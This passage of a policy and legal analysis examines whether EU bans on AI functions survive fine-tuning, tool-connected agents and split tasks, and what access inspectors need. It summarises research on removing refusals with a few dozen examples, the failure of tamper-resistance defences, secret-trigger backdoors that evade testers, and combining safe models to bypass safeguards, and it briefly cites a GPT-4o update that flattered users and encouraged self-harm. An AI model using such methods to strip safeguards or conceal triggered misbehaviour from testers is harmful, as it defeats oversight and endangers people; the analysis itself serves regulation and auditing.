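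Retraining on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less severely. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high-school students, relies on the model's original refusals and does not notice that retraining has weakened them. A business could lose a legally required safeguard even if nobody wanted the forbidden function.

Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, with up to eight billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to weights or internal activations. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. In a smaller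 trial, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise the score to 0.86 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The 10% limit makes these results more worrying because it excludes careless tampering that ruins a model. When the researchers removed the limit, one model's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. That model looked more harmful on the test but might not have been much help in practice.

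### Restoring a function and teaching a new one

In these experiments, the models could already do most of what they refused to do. If a model never learned virology, ten examples can't uncover that knowledge, so someone has to supply it.

The table compares the retraining needed to restore a refused function with the retraining needed to teach a subject missing from the training data. For Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, catching up means predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model does. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted far more retraining, probably in part because answering specialised questions about pathogens is harder.

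| Starting point | Study | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | Qi and colleagues | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Complied with nearly any harmful instruction |
| Model refuses | Hossain and colleagues | 64 examples | Harmfulness score of 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Subject filtered out | Glarou and Jaggi | 0.10 million tokens | Caught up at predicting medical text |
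| Subject filtered out and suppressed | Glarou and Jaggi | 2.09 million tokens | Caught up at predicting medical text |
| Subject filtered out | O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million tokens | Still resisted |

Even the larger amounts are small compared with pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Filtering and suppression increase the fine-tuning needed to obtain a forbidden function, but a determined organisation could still do it.

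### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to restore functions the models refused to perform and to add new abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch. They worked on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

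Training the model not to refuse brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology results improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more skilled, but it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Its hacking results barely improved, and without hints it solved none of the simulated networks. It had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

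OpenAI used the results to help decide whether to release the weights. The fine-tuned model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on most tests. The company had rated o3 below "High" capability, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in either field. The researchers also found that other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests, so its release would add little risk.

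That comparison would not help a provider whose model had a prohibited function, because the function does not become lawful when a rival already offers it. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have achieved more.

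The result applies to a 2025 model and is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026. Other developers could repeat the method, but few seem to have done so. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

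Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy on its own computers, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. The provider can screen the examples, add safety training, test the new copy and refuse to offer it if it fails. It can also keep its usual filters around the copy, which work even if fine-tuning has stopped the model from refusing requests.

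Screening the training data is not enough. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples without any explicitly toxic content, and models trained on them would fulfil almost any harmful instruction. Casper and colleagues describe reliably detecting disguised training data as an open problem. Testing the fine-tuned model is better because it doesn't depend on recognising bad examples, but a customer could train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably see no misbehaviour.

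Despite these weaknesses, a ban can survive hosted fine-tuning fairly well. An inspector can ask the provider for the customer's examples, the test results and the fine-tuned copy. If the safeguards fail, the provider can withdraw the copy.

A developer that publishes its weights gives up all of these controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the main concern. But only one person needs the skill if others can download the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

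### Training models to resist tampering

Developers of open-weight models have to build any lasting protection into the weights before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, often by simulating an attacker's retraining and training the model to withstand it. Casper and colleagues found that papers introducing a defence often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in independent tests even the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this estimate.

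Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and found that none withstood their strongest attacks. TAR, which had made an earlier model resistant but barely fluent, reduced the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version published by TAR's inventors resisted attacks somewhat better, but it scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

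The defences were more useful against a weak attacker. With at most 64 training steps and only 2% of the data harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a business that retrains a model on data it has not checked properly, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the model's refusals.

The latest methods have not changed this. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) describes a defence that "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and more aggressive retraining still made the model more harmful. Delay helps if it makes an attack expensive, but Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

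*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., October 2026) retests the *Deep Ignorance* models and casts doubt on the strongest evidence for data filtering. It shows that two models can give identical answers and hold the same information, yet relearn at different speeds because their weights represent that information differently. After the researchers changed the filtered model's representation, it reached 69.3% on the biology questions used for retraining, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On new questions it scored 54%, compared with the unfiltered model's 60%, so some difference may have remained. These runs lasted only 293 steps and do not show what would happen over the 10,000 steps of the original study.

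The researchers could also make the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge. An inspector who took slow relearning as proof that a function was absent could therefore approve a model that still had the knowledge.

### When is retraining a "significant technical modification"?

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images applies to a general-purpose system only if the forbidden output is available "without requiring significant technical modification", a phrase that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not define. A court could judge significance by the cost and skill involved, or by how much the system's behaviour changes. Retraining on 64 examples is trivial by the first measure but significant by the second, because a system that refused requests now complies with them.

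The significance of a change seems better measured by the cost and skill it requires than by its effect. If any change that restored the function counted as significant, a developer could rely on a refusal that anyone could remove for 20 cents. However, measuring by cost and skill would bring many open-weight image models within the ban's scope, since cheap retraining can defeat most known safeguards. Their developers would then have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and it would not be enough to show that other developers' safeguards also fail to withstand retraining.

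Suppose a developer publishes an image model that does not undress people. To add this function, a stranger trains a LoRA, a small file of extra weights used alongside the original ones, and 50,000 people download it. Making the file took some technical work, but using it takes a few clicks. The regulation does not specify whether the stranger's work or the users' work counts.

A victim could argue that the test concerns what a user has to do, and that the output is now easy to obtain. The developer could reply that the output comes from someone else's training, while the regulation refers to the system's own "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". The developer has the better argument if it released the model before the file existed. Its position would be weaker for the next version, because this misuse would be known by then. A website that runs the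 model and lets visitors load the file would be in an even weaker position, since it could block the file.

The person who made the file is the more obvious target. Alexandersson (2026) argues in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary on digital rights, that someone who makes such an add-on to undress people counts as a provider, but that it is less clear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of extra weights is not obviously a system. If a court held that it is not one, all three parties might escape the ban. The original developer could point to the modification, the add-on's maker could say it had supplied no system, and a private user is not a deployer. The British offence of supplying nudification tools avoids this problem because it covers electronic files as well as finished products.

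### The one-third threshold

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on these duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

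A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who cannot estimate this should use a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and one-third of 10²³ operations for other models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

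Restoring a banned function takes far less computing power than this. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with 300 million. For a model of fixed size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.05% of the original amount, or about 1/600 of the threshold. Removing a refusal with 64 examples would take far less still. The threshold is based on how much computing power someone used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to whether they restored a banned function.

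A regulator might still be able to act below the one-third threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the assessment as case by case and one-third as a presumption, so a small modification that added a dangerous capability could perhaps count as significant. But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third, which leaves little room for this argument.

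The threshold also does not protect someone who builds a nudification app on a retrained model, because the app is a system and its maker is the provider of that system. But people who publish only modified weights may be below the threshold for model providers and outside the prohibition on systems, even though those weights restore the function that the law forbids.

### Who should answer for an open-weight model?

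The best reason to hold the original developer responsible is that it is the last party able to act before copies spread. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded over three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. People who modify open models may be anonymous or live in another country. Modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

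The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers consider the many versions of a model that others could make, as well as the one they publish. It treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release, and also recommends audits with full access to the weights.

On the other side, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A developer that had to answer for every later version could protect itself only by not publishing the weights. That would be a loss for research, because open models let outsiders do work that a company might not permit on its own servers. AlgorithmWatch (2026) objects to liability for every misuse on the same grounds. Also, the person who modifies the model is the one who chose the forbidden purpose.

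For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment, EU law already shifts responsibility to anyone who changes the system in certain ways. Whoever does so becomes the provider of the new version, and the original provider is no longer responsible for it. The original provider must still supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that others are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. These rules do not apply to the prohibitions in Article 5.

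Recital 12 of the 2026 regulation takes a middle position on intimate images by making a developer's duty to correct misuse depend on how it released the system. A developer can therefore reduce its later duties by giving up control of the system, and the recital does not explicitly require it to do more before release in return.

A ban should apply to the developer before the weights are released, while the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, let customers fine-tune it there and see what they try to do. Before releasing the weights, it could test whether cheap retraining or known add-ons restore the forbidden function. Anyone who deliberately restored that function afterwards would be legally responsible for the modified version, even if they published only its weights. An inspector could check the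 developer's compliance by repeating its tests on the published weights, and could use the training data and messages of whoever modified the model as evidence of purpose.

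## Does a ban survive when the model is connected to tools and other models?

A product can gain a forbidden function without any change to its model's weights. On its own, a language model only produces text. It can describe how to break into a network, but it can't break in without software that runs its commands. Developers call this software a scaffold. It gives the model instructions, passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results and determines when to stop.

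An agent combines a model with a scaffold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act doesn't define agents but regulates them as systems, separately from the models inside them. An agent may have a function that none of its components has.

### A tool supplies the missing ability

A model connected to a search engine can find facts that its developer filtered out of the training data, because it can use information supplied in its prompt. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can write a short program and have a computer run it. A model that handles only text can send a request to a second model that makes pictures.

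In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much such additions improve performance by comparing a model that had the addition with a larger model that did not. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a tool as an unaided model trained with C′, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

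One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, mathematics and time. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computing power at least 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the computing power of its original training.

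Most of the additions in the survey had a gain of more than five. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and the models are now very old. For a ban, the low cost matters more than the exact gains, because many people can connect a leading model to a tool, while few companies can afford to train one.

### Planning and retrying

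A scaffold can also improve a model's performance without supplying a new ability. Suppose a model completes a task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the scaffold can recognise a success, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, 50 attempts give about a 92% chance of at least one success. An inspector who allowed only one attempt would probably record a failure.

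More recent agents still depend on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on the same questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, changing only the scaffold moved Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on these questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

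The effect is much smaller in some other tests. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores on a software-repair test ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. *Model or Scaffold* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold on two public leaderboards. It still recommends testing a model in the scaffold that people will use, because the particular combination of model and scaffold always made some difference.

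A scaffold is therefore unlikely to turn a very weak model into a strong one. But a law that forbids a function creates a threshold, and a better scaffold alone could take a model across it.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Suppose an employer wants to know which employees are upset. One program measures the pitch, speed and pauses of each voice in a recorded meeting and puts the figures in a table. A language model then uses the table to identify Jonas as probably agitated. An inspector who tested the two separately might find nothing wrong with either, because the first program doesn't identify emotions and the language model doesn't receive any sound. But together they infer an employee's emotions from his voice, which the AI Act prohibits.

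A developer might create this combination without noticing the problem, or someone could deliberately split a task to avoid safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combinations of individually safe models can do what none of them does alone. A provider can test the combinations it sells, but it can't test its model with every other model a customer might use.

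### A text-only assistant gets an image editor

Suppose a company sells a text-only assistant in the EU. The assistant has passed every test for intimate images because it can't make pictures. The company then adds a tool that calls another firm's image editor. A user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. The scaffold sends the editor the photograph and an instruction from the language model. The editor returns a picture, and the assistant displays it.

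A court would probably find that both the editor and the assistant generate the picture. The editor clearly does, since its model computes the pixels. The assistant's case is less clear because the European Union's 2026 regulation does not define "generates". The assistant company could argue that its product only passes messages along, like a web browser. Unlike a browser's maker, however, the company chooses the editor and supplies the model that writes the instruction. The regulation's test for providers also covers forbidden output that a system's "architecture" or "user-facing functionalities" make foreseeable, and both terms fit a product that gets its pictures through a tool.

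On that reading, the editor firm is the provider of the editor, and the assistant company is the provider of the assistant, even if another developer trained the assistant's language model. That developer has the weakest connection to the picture because it supplied only a model that writes text.

The assistant company probably could not avoid the ban by arguing that it placed its product on the market before adding the tool. "Placing on the market" refers to the first time a company supplies a system, but EU product law can treat a substantially changed product as a new one. Accepting the company's argument would also make the ban very easy to evade.

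The assistant company could perhaps comply by relying on the editor's filter, because the regulation requires adequate safeguards but does not specify who has to build them. But the editor firm could weaken its filter without telling anyone, and a text-only model could not inspect the returned pictures. The assistant company would need its own image filter or a reliable way to learn of changes to the editor's.

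Responsibility is harder to assign if a customer makes the connection. An advertising agency that connects the editor for its own staff may have put a new system into service under its own name, which would make it a provider as well as a deployer. A private user who does the same at home isn't a deployer, so a regulator would have to show that the assistant company made the result foreseeable by allowing such connections.

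*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the legal separation between provider and deployer "collapses" in agents built from several components. This seems exaggerated when one company chooses the tool and sells the finished product, but it fairly describes products that customers assemble themselves.

### Information and control along the chain

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. In the example, the assistant company may not know how often the editor's filter fails, and the editor firm may not know what the assistant's users originally asked for.

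EU law partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The duty does not extend to prohibited practices as such, so a company offering an ordinary assistant would have to negotiate access to the editor's test results itself.

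*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system built on another company's model as a stack of layers and proposes a register of who holds each one. It argues that owning the finished system should not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. This is persuasive for repairs, because the assistant company can't fix the editor's filter, but much less so for the decision to connect the editor, which the assistant company alone made.

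### Which test results still hold

Adding the editor affects each earlier test result differently.

| Result before the connection | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| The language model cannot output a picture | Yes, because its weights and output format have not changed |
| The assistant cannot give a user an intimate image | No, because the editor may supply one |
| The language model refuses written requests for such images | Not necessarily, because it now has new instructions and can call a tool as well as answer |
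| The editor's filter fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests | Only for requests like those in the original test, and the language model may word them differently |

A model can get the same overall score in two scaffolds but succeed at different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. An inspector checking for one function could not assume that a result from one scaffold applied to the other.

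### Certifying a configuration

A certificate for an assembled system should therefore state exactly what the testers examined, including the model version, its instructions, the tools it can call, what each tool may do and how many attempts the scaffold allows. Nannini and colleagues consider a similar list the provider's most basic compliance task. Theirs is an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

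Permissions can make this list much more useful. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. The provider should enforce such limits outside the language model. If the agent's account has no right to send email, a jailbroken model's attempt to send it will fail unless the agent can obtain other credentials.

Each optional tool doubles the number of configurations, so a product with 20 of them has 2²⁰, or about a million. Testers could start with all 20 switched on, since that version has access to everything the others have. Passing that test would not show that the other configurations comply, because a model may perform worse when it has too many tools to choose from, and one of the tools may be a safeguard that a customer can switch off. A provider could make certification easier by offering only a few fixed combinations.

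A certificate also has to lapse when a component changes in a way that could affect the result. This is manageable for software the provider controls, but an outside service may replace its model without changing its name or address. The provider would need a contract requiring notice of such changes, or would have to repeat important tests regularly.

Some agents have no complete list of tools. An agent that can install software, write its own programs and call any service on the internet may acquire an image editor that did not exist when testers examined the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the AI Act rests on the unstated assumptions that people can define a system's boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable. Neither assumption fits such an agent well. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically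 on agents or autonomous tool use.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that companies offering general-purpose agent platforms either restrict the permitted uses, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. An inspector checking for a prohibited function can test little in a contract. A technical restriction, such as allowing the agent to contact only approved services, restores a list that testers can examine, but it also makes an open-ended agent much less useful.

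Davidson and colleagues proposed leaving a "safety buffer" by applying protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, to allow for later improvements. This makes sense for an ability that improves gradually, such as hacking. It would not have helped with the text-only assistant, which went from making no pictures to making very good ones as soon as the company connected the editor.

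### Tools as places to enforce a ban

Tools can also make a ban easier to enforce. An engineer can disconnect an image editor in minutes, and an inspector can then check that the assistant no longer has the credentials to call it. When a function depends on a separate tool, removing the function is much more like removing a feature from ordinary software.

Software can also block or record each call to a tool. A log can contain the time, the account, the instruction and the result. If the picture of the colleague was not blocked, the log could show whether the editor's filter had examined it and whether the assistant had changed the user's wording. This would help a regulator decide which provider's safeguard had failed, although storing intimate pictures as evidence would create a serious privacy risk.

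Restricting access to a tool works best when the main model cannot perform the banned function itself, the tool runs on a server that its owner controls, and the agent has no other route to a similar tool. It works poorly when the main model can already perform the function. For example, disconnecting every tool from an assistant that can interpret faces would not stop it from guessing an employee's mood.

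Open-weight models also weaken this kind of control. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that at least two nudification sites send users' photographs to a model that the sites label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If another company hosts the model for the sites, that company could refuse the requests, but no outside model provider can block them if the sites run their own copies.

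Regulators may still be able to reach the businesses that such sites depend on. Mantzarlis and Shultz report that the sites still rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend giving app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars a duty to check whom they serve. A payment provider could cut off a nudification site without knowing which model it uses. Such measures could reduce the harm considerably, but they would not show that any model or system lacked the function.

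Logs are least useful when someone splits a task between unrelated services. If the employer sends the meeting recording to one company for voice measurements and gives the table to another company's assistant, each company logs only half the task, and the employer may be the only one with evidence of all of it.

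## Who can check compliance, and what access do they need?

Logs and company records can prove a breach only if someone has the legal power to demand them. For the EU's prohibitions, that power belongs to the European Commission's AI Office in some cases and to national authorities in others, depending largely on who made the model.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

The amended Article 75 of the AI Act makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for a system based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. The AI Office is also responsible for every AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The same-developer rule has exceptions, including medical devices and other products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, and some systems provided by police forces and financial institutions.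 National authorities supervise the systems covered by these exceptions and all remaining systems. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer is the provider or belongs to its group.

The AI Office therefore supervises Grok and ChatGPT's image generator. National authorities supervise a nudification site that runs Alibaba's Qwen, or an employer that uses an assistant to judge its staff's moods. Köver describes the AI Office as only coordinating national supervision of the prohibitions, which is roughly right for most nudification sites but wrong for Grok.

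One unlawful picture could lead to investigations by two regulators. If a text-only assistant runs on another developer's model and calls an outside image editor, a national authority would supervise the assistant. The AI Office would supervise the editor if the editor's maker also built the general-purpose model inside it.

A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office of non-compliance can send the Office a reasoned request to act. The Office then has up to four months to reply that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Grok produced a flood of sexualised images in only days, so four months is a long time to wait for a decision on whether to act.

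### What the authorities can demand

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or require it by formal decision. Officials can inspect a system remotely. They can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices, with a court's permission where national law requires it. The right of entry is of limited use against a company that keeps its weights and engineers in California.

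The AI Office's most important power for checking a function is to order companies to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It may appoint outside experts to help. It can also order a company to preserve documents and data, which arguably include the weights of old model versions. Providers replace their models often, and without the old weights an inspector could not repeat a test on the model that produced an unlawful image.

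The regulation does not define "access". A company might offer an ordinary account, while the AI Office might want the right to retrain the model or access to it without its filters. The AI Office has the better argument when it can't assess the safeguards without such access, but the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

The maximum fine for refusing to comply with an inspection is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, well below the maximum for breaching a prohibition, so a company that has breached one might prefer to refuse. Article 75c makes refusal less attractive by adding payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

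A company under investigation can also offer commitments. The AI Office may make them binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information. Commitments could add some of the precision that the ban on intimate images lacks. An image-editing company might commit to a maximum failure rate on a named test, which an inspector could check much more easily than whether its safeguards are "adequate".

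The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models under Article 92. It can evaluate a model to establish compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An evaluation could produce useful evidence about a forbidden function, but it would not by itself prove a breach of Article 5, which prohibits practices involving systems.

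National authorities can conduct remote monitoring and obtain documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. However, the rights to training data and source code in Article 74 of the Act concern high-risk systems, and a nudification app or an ordinary assistant may not be high-risk. If it isn't, an authority has to rely more on the EU's general product-surveillance law, which lets it demand technical information, buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it.

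A false identity is very useful for inspecting a nudification site, which might otherwise behave better for an inspector than for its customers. But an authority investigating an app built on another company's model may struggle to get information about that model. The Act has a procedure for obtaining it through the AI Office within 30 days, but that procedure also refers to high-risk systems.

### How many countries were ready

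Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 states, and three of those were provisional (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Some states were not ready when the ban on intimate images began to apply in December. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, the week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Belgium expects its postal and telecommunications regulator to take the main role, but the Belgian parliament has not yet approved the necessary law or set a date for a vote.

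*Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* (Bos, 2026) confirms that these three countries had not named a supervisor by 4 December. The Netherlands had chosen its data protection authority for the role but had not passed the implementing law. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has had the role since the summer and received more than 40 new posts for it.

The other 24 states include the Netherlands, so not all of them were ready. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* is much more positive, reporting that every state notified the Commission of its authorities. Both accounts could be partly right. Belgium, for example, had told the Commission about its planned structure before giving anyone the legal power to act.

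In a press release on the first day of the ban, two Green members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to enforce it immediately (Die Grünen, *Schilling/Grüne*, 2026). However, the Commission is usually not the competent authority for small nudification sites built on other companies' models. If a member state fails to appoint a competent authority, the Commission can take it to court, but this is slow. Meanwhile, victims can complain to an authority or go to court themselves, and the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems under the AI Office.

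### What each level of access can show

Legal power to inspect a product doesn't guarantee the technical access needed to check a particular claim. The table shows what each kind of access can reveal about whether a function is blocked, refused, suppressed or absent.

| Access | What an inspector could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product gave or withheld the forbidden output in the tests | Which of the four states explains a missing output |
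| Interface with safeguards off | The function was only blocked, if the model complies once the filters are off; it was refused, if only a version without refusal training complies | Whether the function is suppressed or absent, if that version fails too |
| Fine-tuning through the provider's service | The function was suppressed, if a little retraining restores it | Whether a failed attempt reflects the model or the provider's limits on retraining |
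| Weights | The function is absent within a stated budget, if the strongest attacks and retraining fail | What a larger budget would achieve, and how the finished product behaves |
| Training data and records | What the developer removed, what it knew and intended, and which safeguards it used | What the model can actually do |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), argues against relying on a public interface. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. The auditor can't examine a system's components separately, so a filter may hide what the model behind it would do. The results also depend heavily on which inputs the auditor tries, and they give little help in finding the cause of a failure.

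An inspector with the weights can search far more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to a prompt, or to the model's internal activations, would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, then choose the changes that raise it most. They can also retrain the model by any method, as often as their budget allows, without the provider seeing or screening the examples. The unlearning experiments showed that a model can pass every ordinary test and still recover the function after a few steps of fine-tuning.

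Casper, Ezell and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These records are often better evidence of purpose than the weights. If a company's messages show that it trained an image model on nude photographs because customers wanted nudification, a regulator may be able to prove the model's intended purpose without running it. Records of data cleaning are weaker evidence that a model lacks a function, because the model may still perform it by combining abilities learned from innocent material.

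Providers have good reasons to resist handing over weights, since a leak could deprive a company of its most valuable asset and give everyone a copy of the model without filters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure facility on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. Either arrangement would address most of these concerns, but the provider would control the computers, so the auditor would need a way to confirm which model was running on them.

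Time and information matter as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets as three separate things. An inspector who has the weights for two days might learn less than one who has a filter-free interface for two months, especially if the second also has the developer's earlier test results.

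The access an inspector needs depends on the law, so demanding the weights in every case would be a mistake. The public interface is enough to check compliance with a law like Minnesota's, and a version without filters could mislead the inspector about what customers get. Under the EU's test for intimate images, an inspector would ideally have both the ordinary product and a version without safeguards.

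### When the test is itself a crime

An inspector who checks whether a system can generate child sexual abuse material may create some. In many countries, producing or possessing such images is a crime even if they are entirely synthetic and the person only wanted to test a filter.

The EU ban's exception for people who test compliance applies only where national law gives them a "without right" defence. Recital 13's reference to "red-teaming and evaluation activities" helps official inspectors and could help a company's own testers, but a recital doesn't create a defence in national criminal law. A test that is lawful in one member state might therefore expose the tester to prosecution in another.

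The UK has chosen to authorise particular testers. In November 2025 the government announced amendments to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. These would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Designation gives testers much more certainty than a general defence they would have to prove in court, but it excludes independent researchers whom ministers have not approved. The NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that the scheme would allow developers to test their models but not require them to.

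The main US federal statutes on child sexual abuse material have no exception for testing AI models. They cover computer-generated images that are virtually indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. One defence to possession applies only to people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That defence was not designed for a tester who needs thousands of attempts to measure a filter's failure rate, and it does not excuse producing the images.

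Testers without legal protection can use substitutes for direct testing. They can check whether a model can depict adult nudity and, separately, ordinary pictures of children, which would suggest that it could combine them. They can also send forbidden prompts to the input filter while the image generator is disconnected. Neither method measures the complete product's failure rate. The first doesn't test the safeguards, and the second doesn't show whether a later safeguard would block a prompt that gets past the filter.

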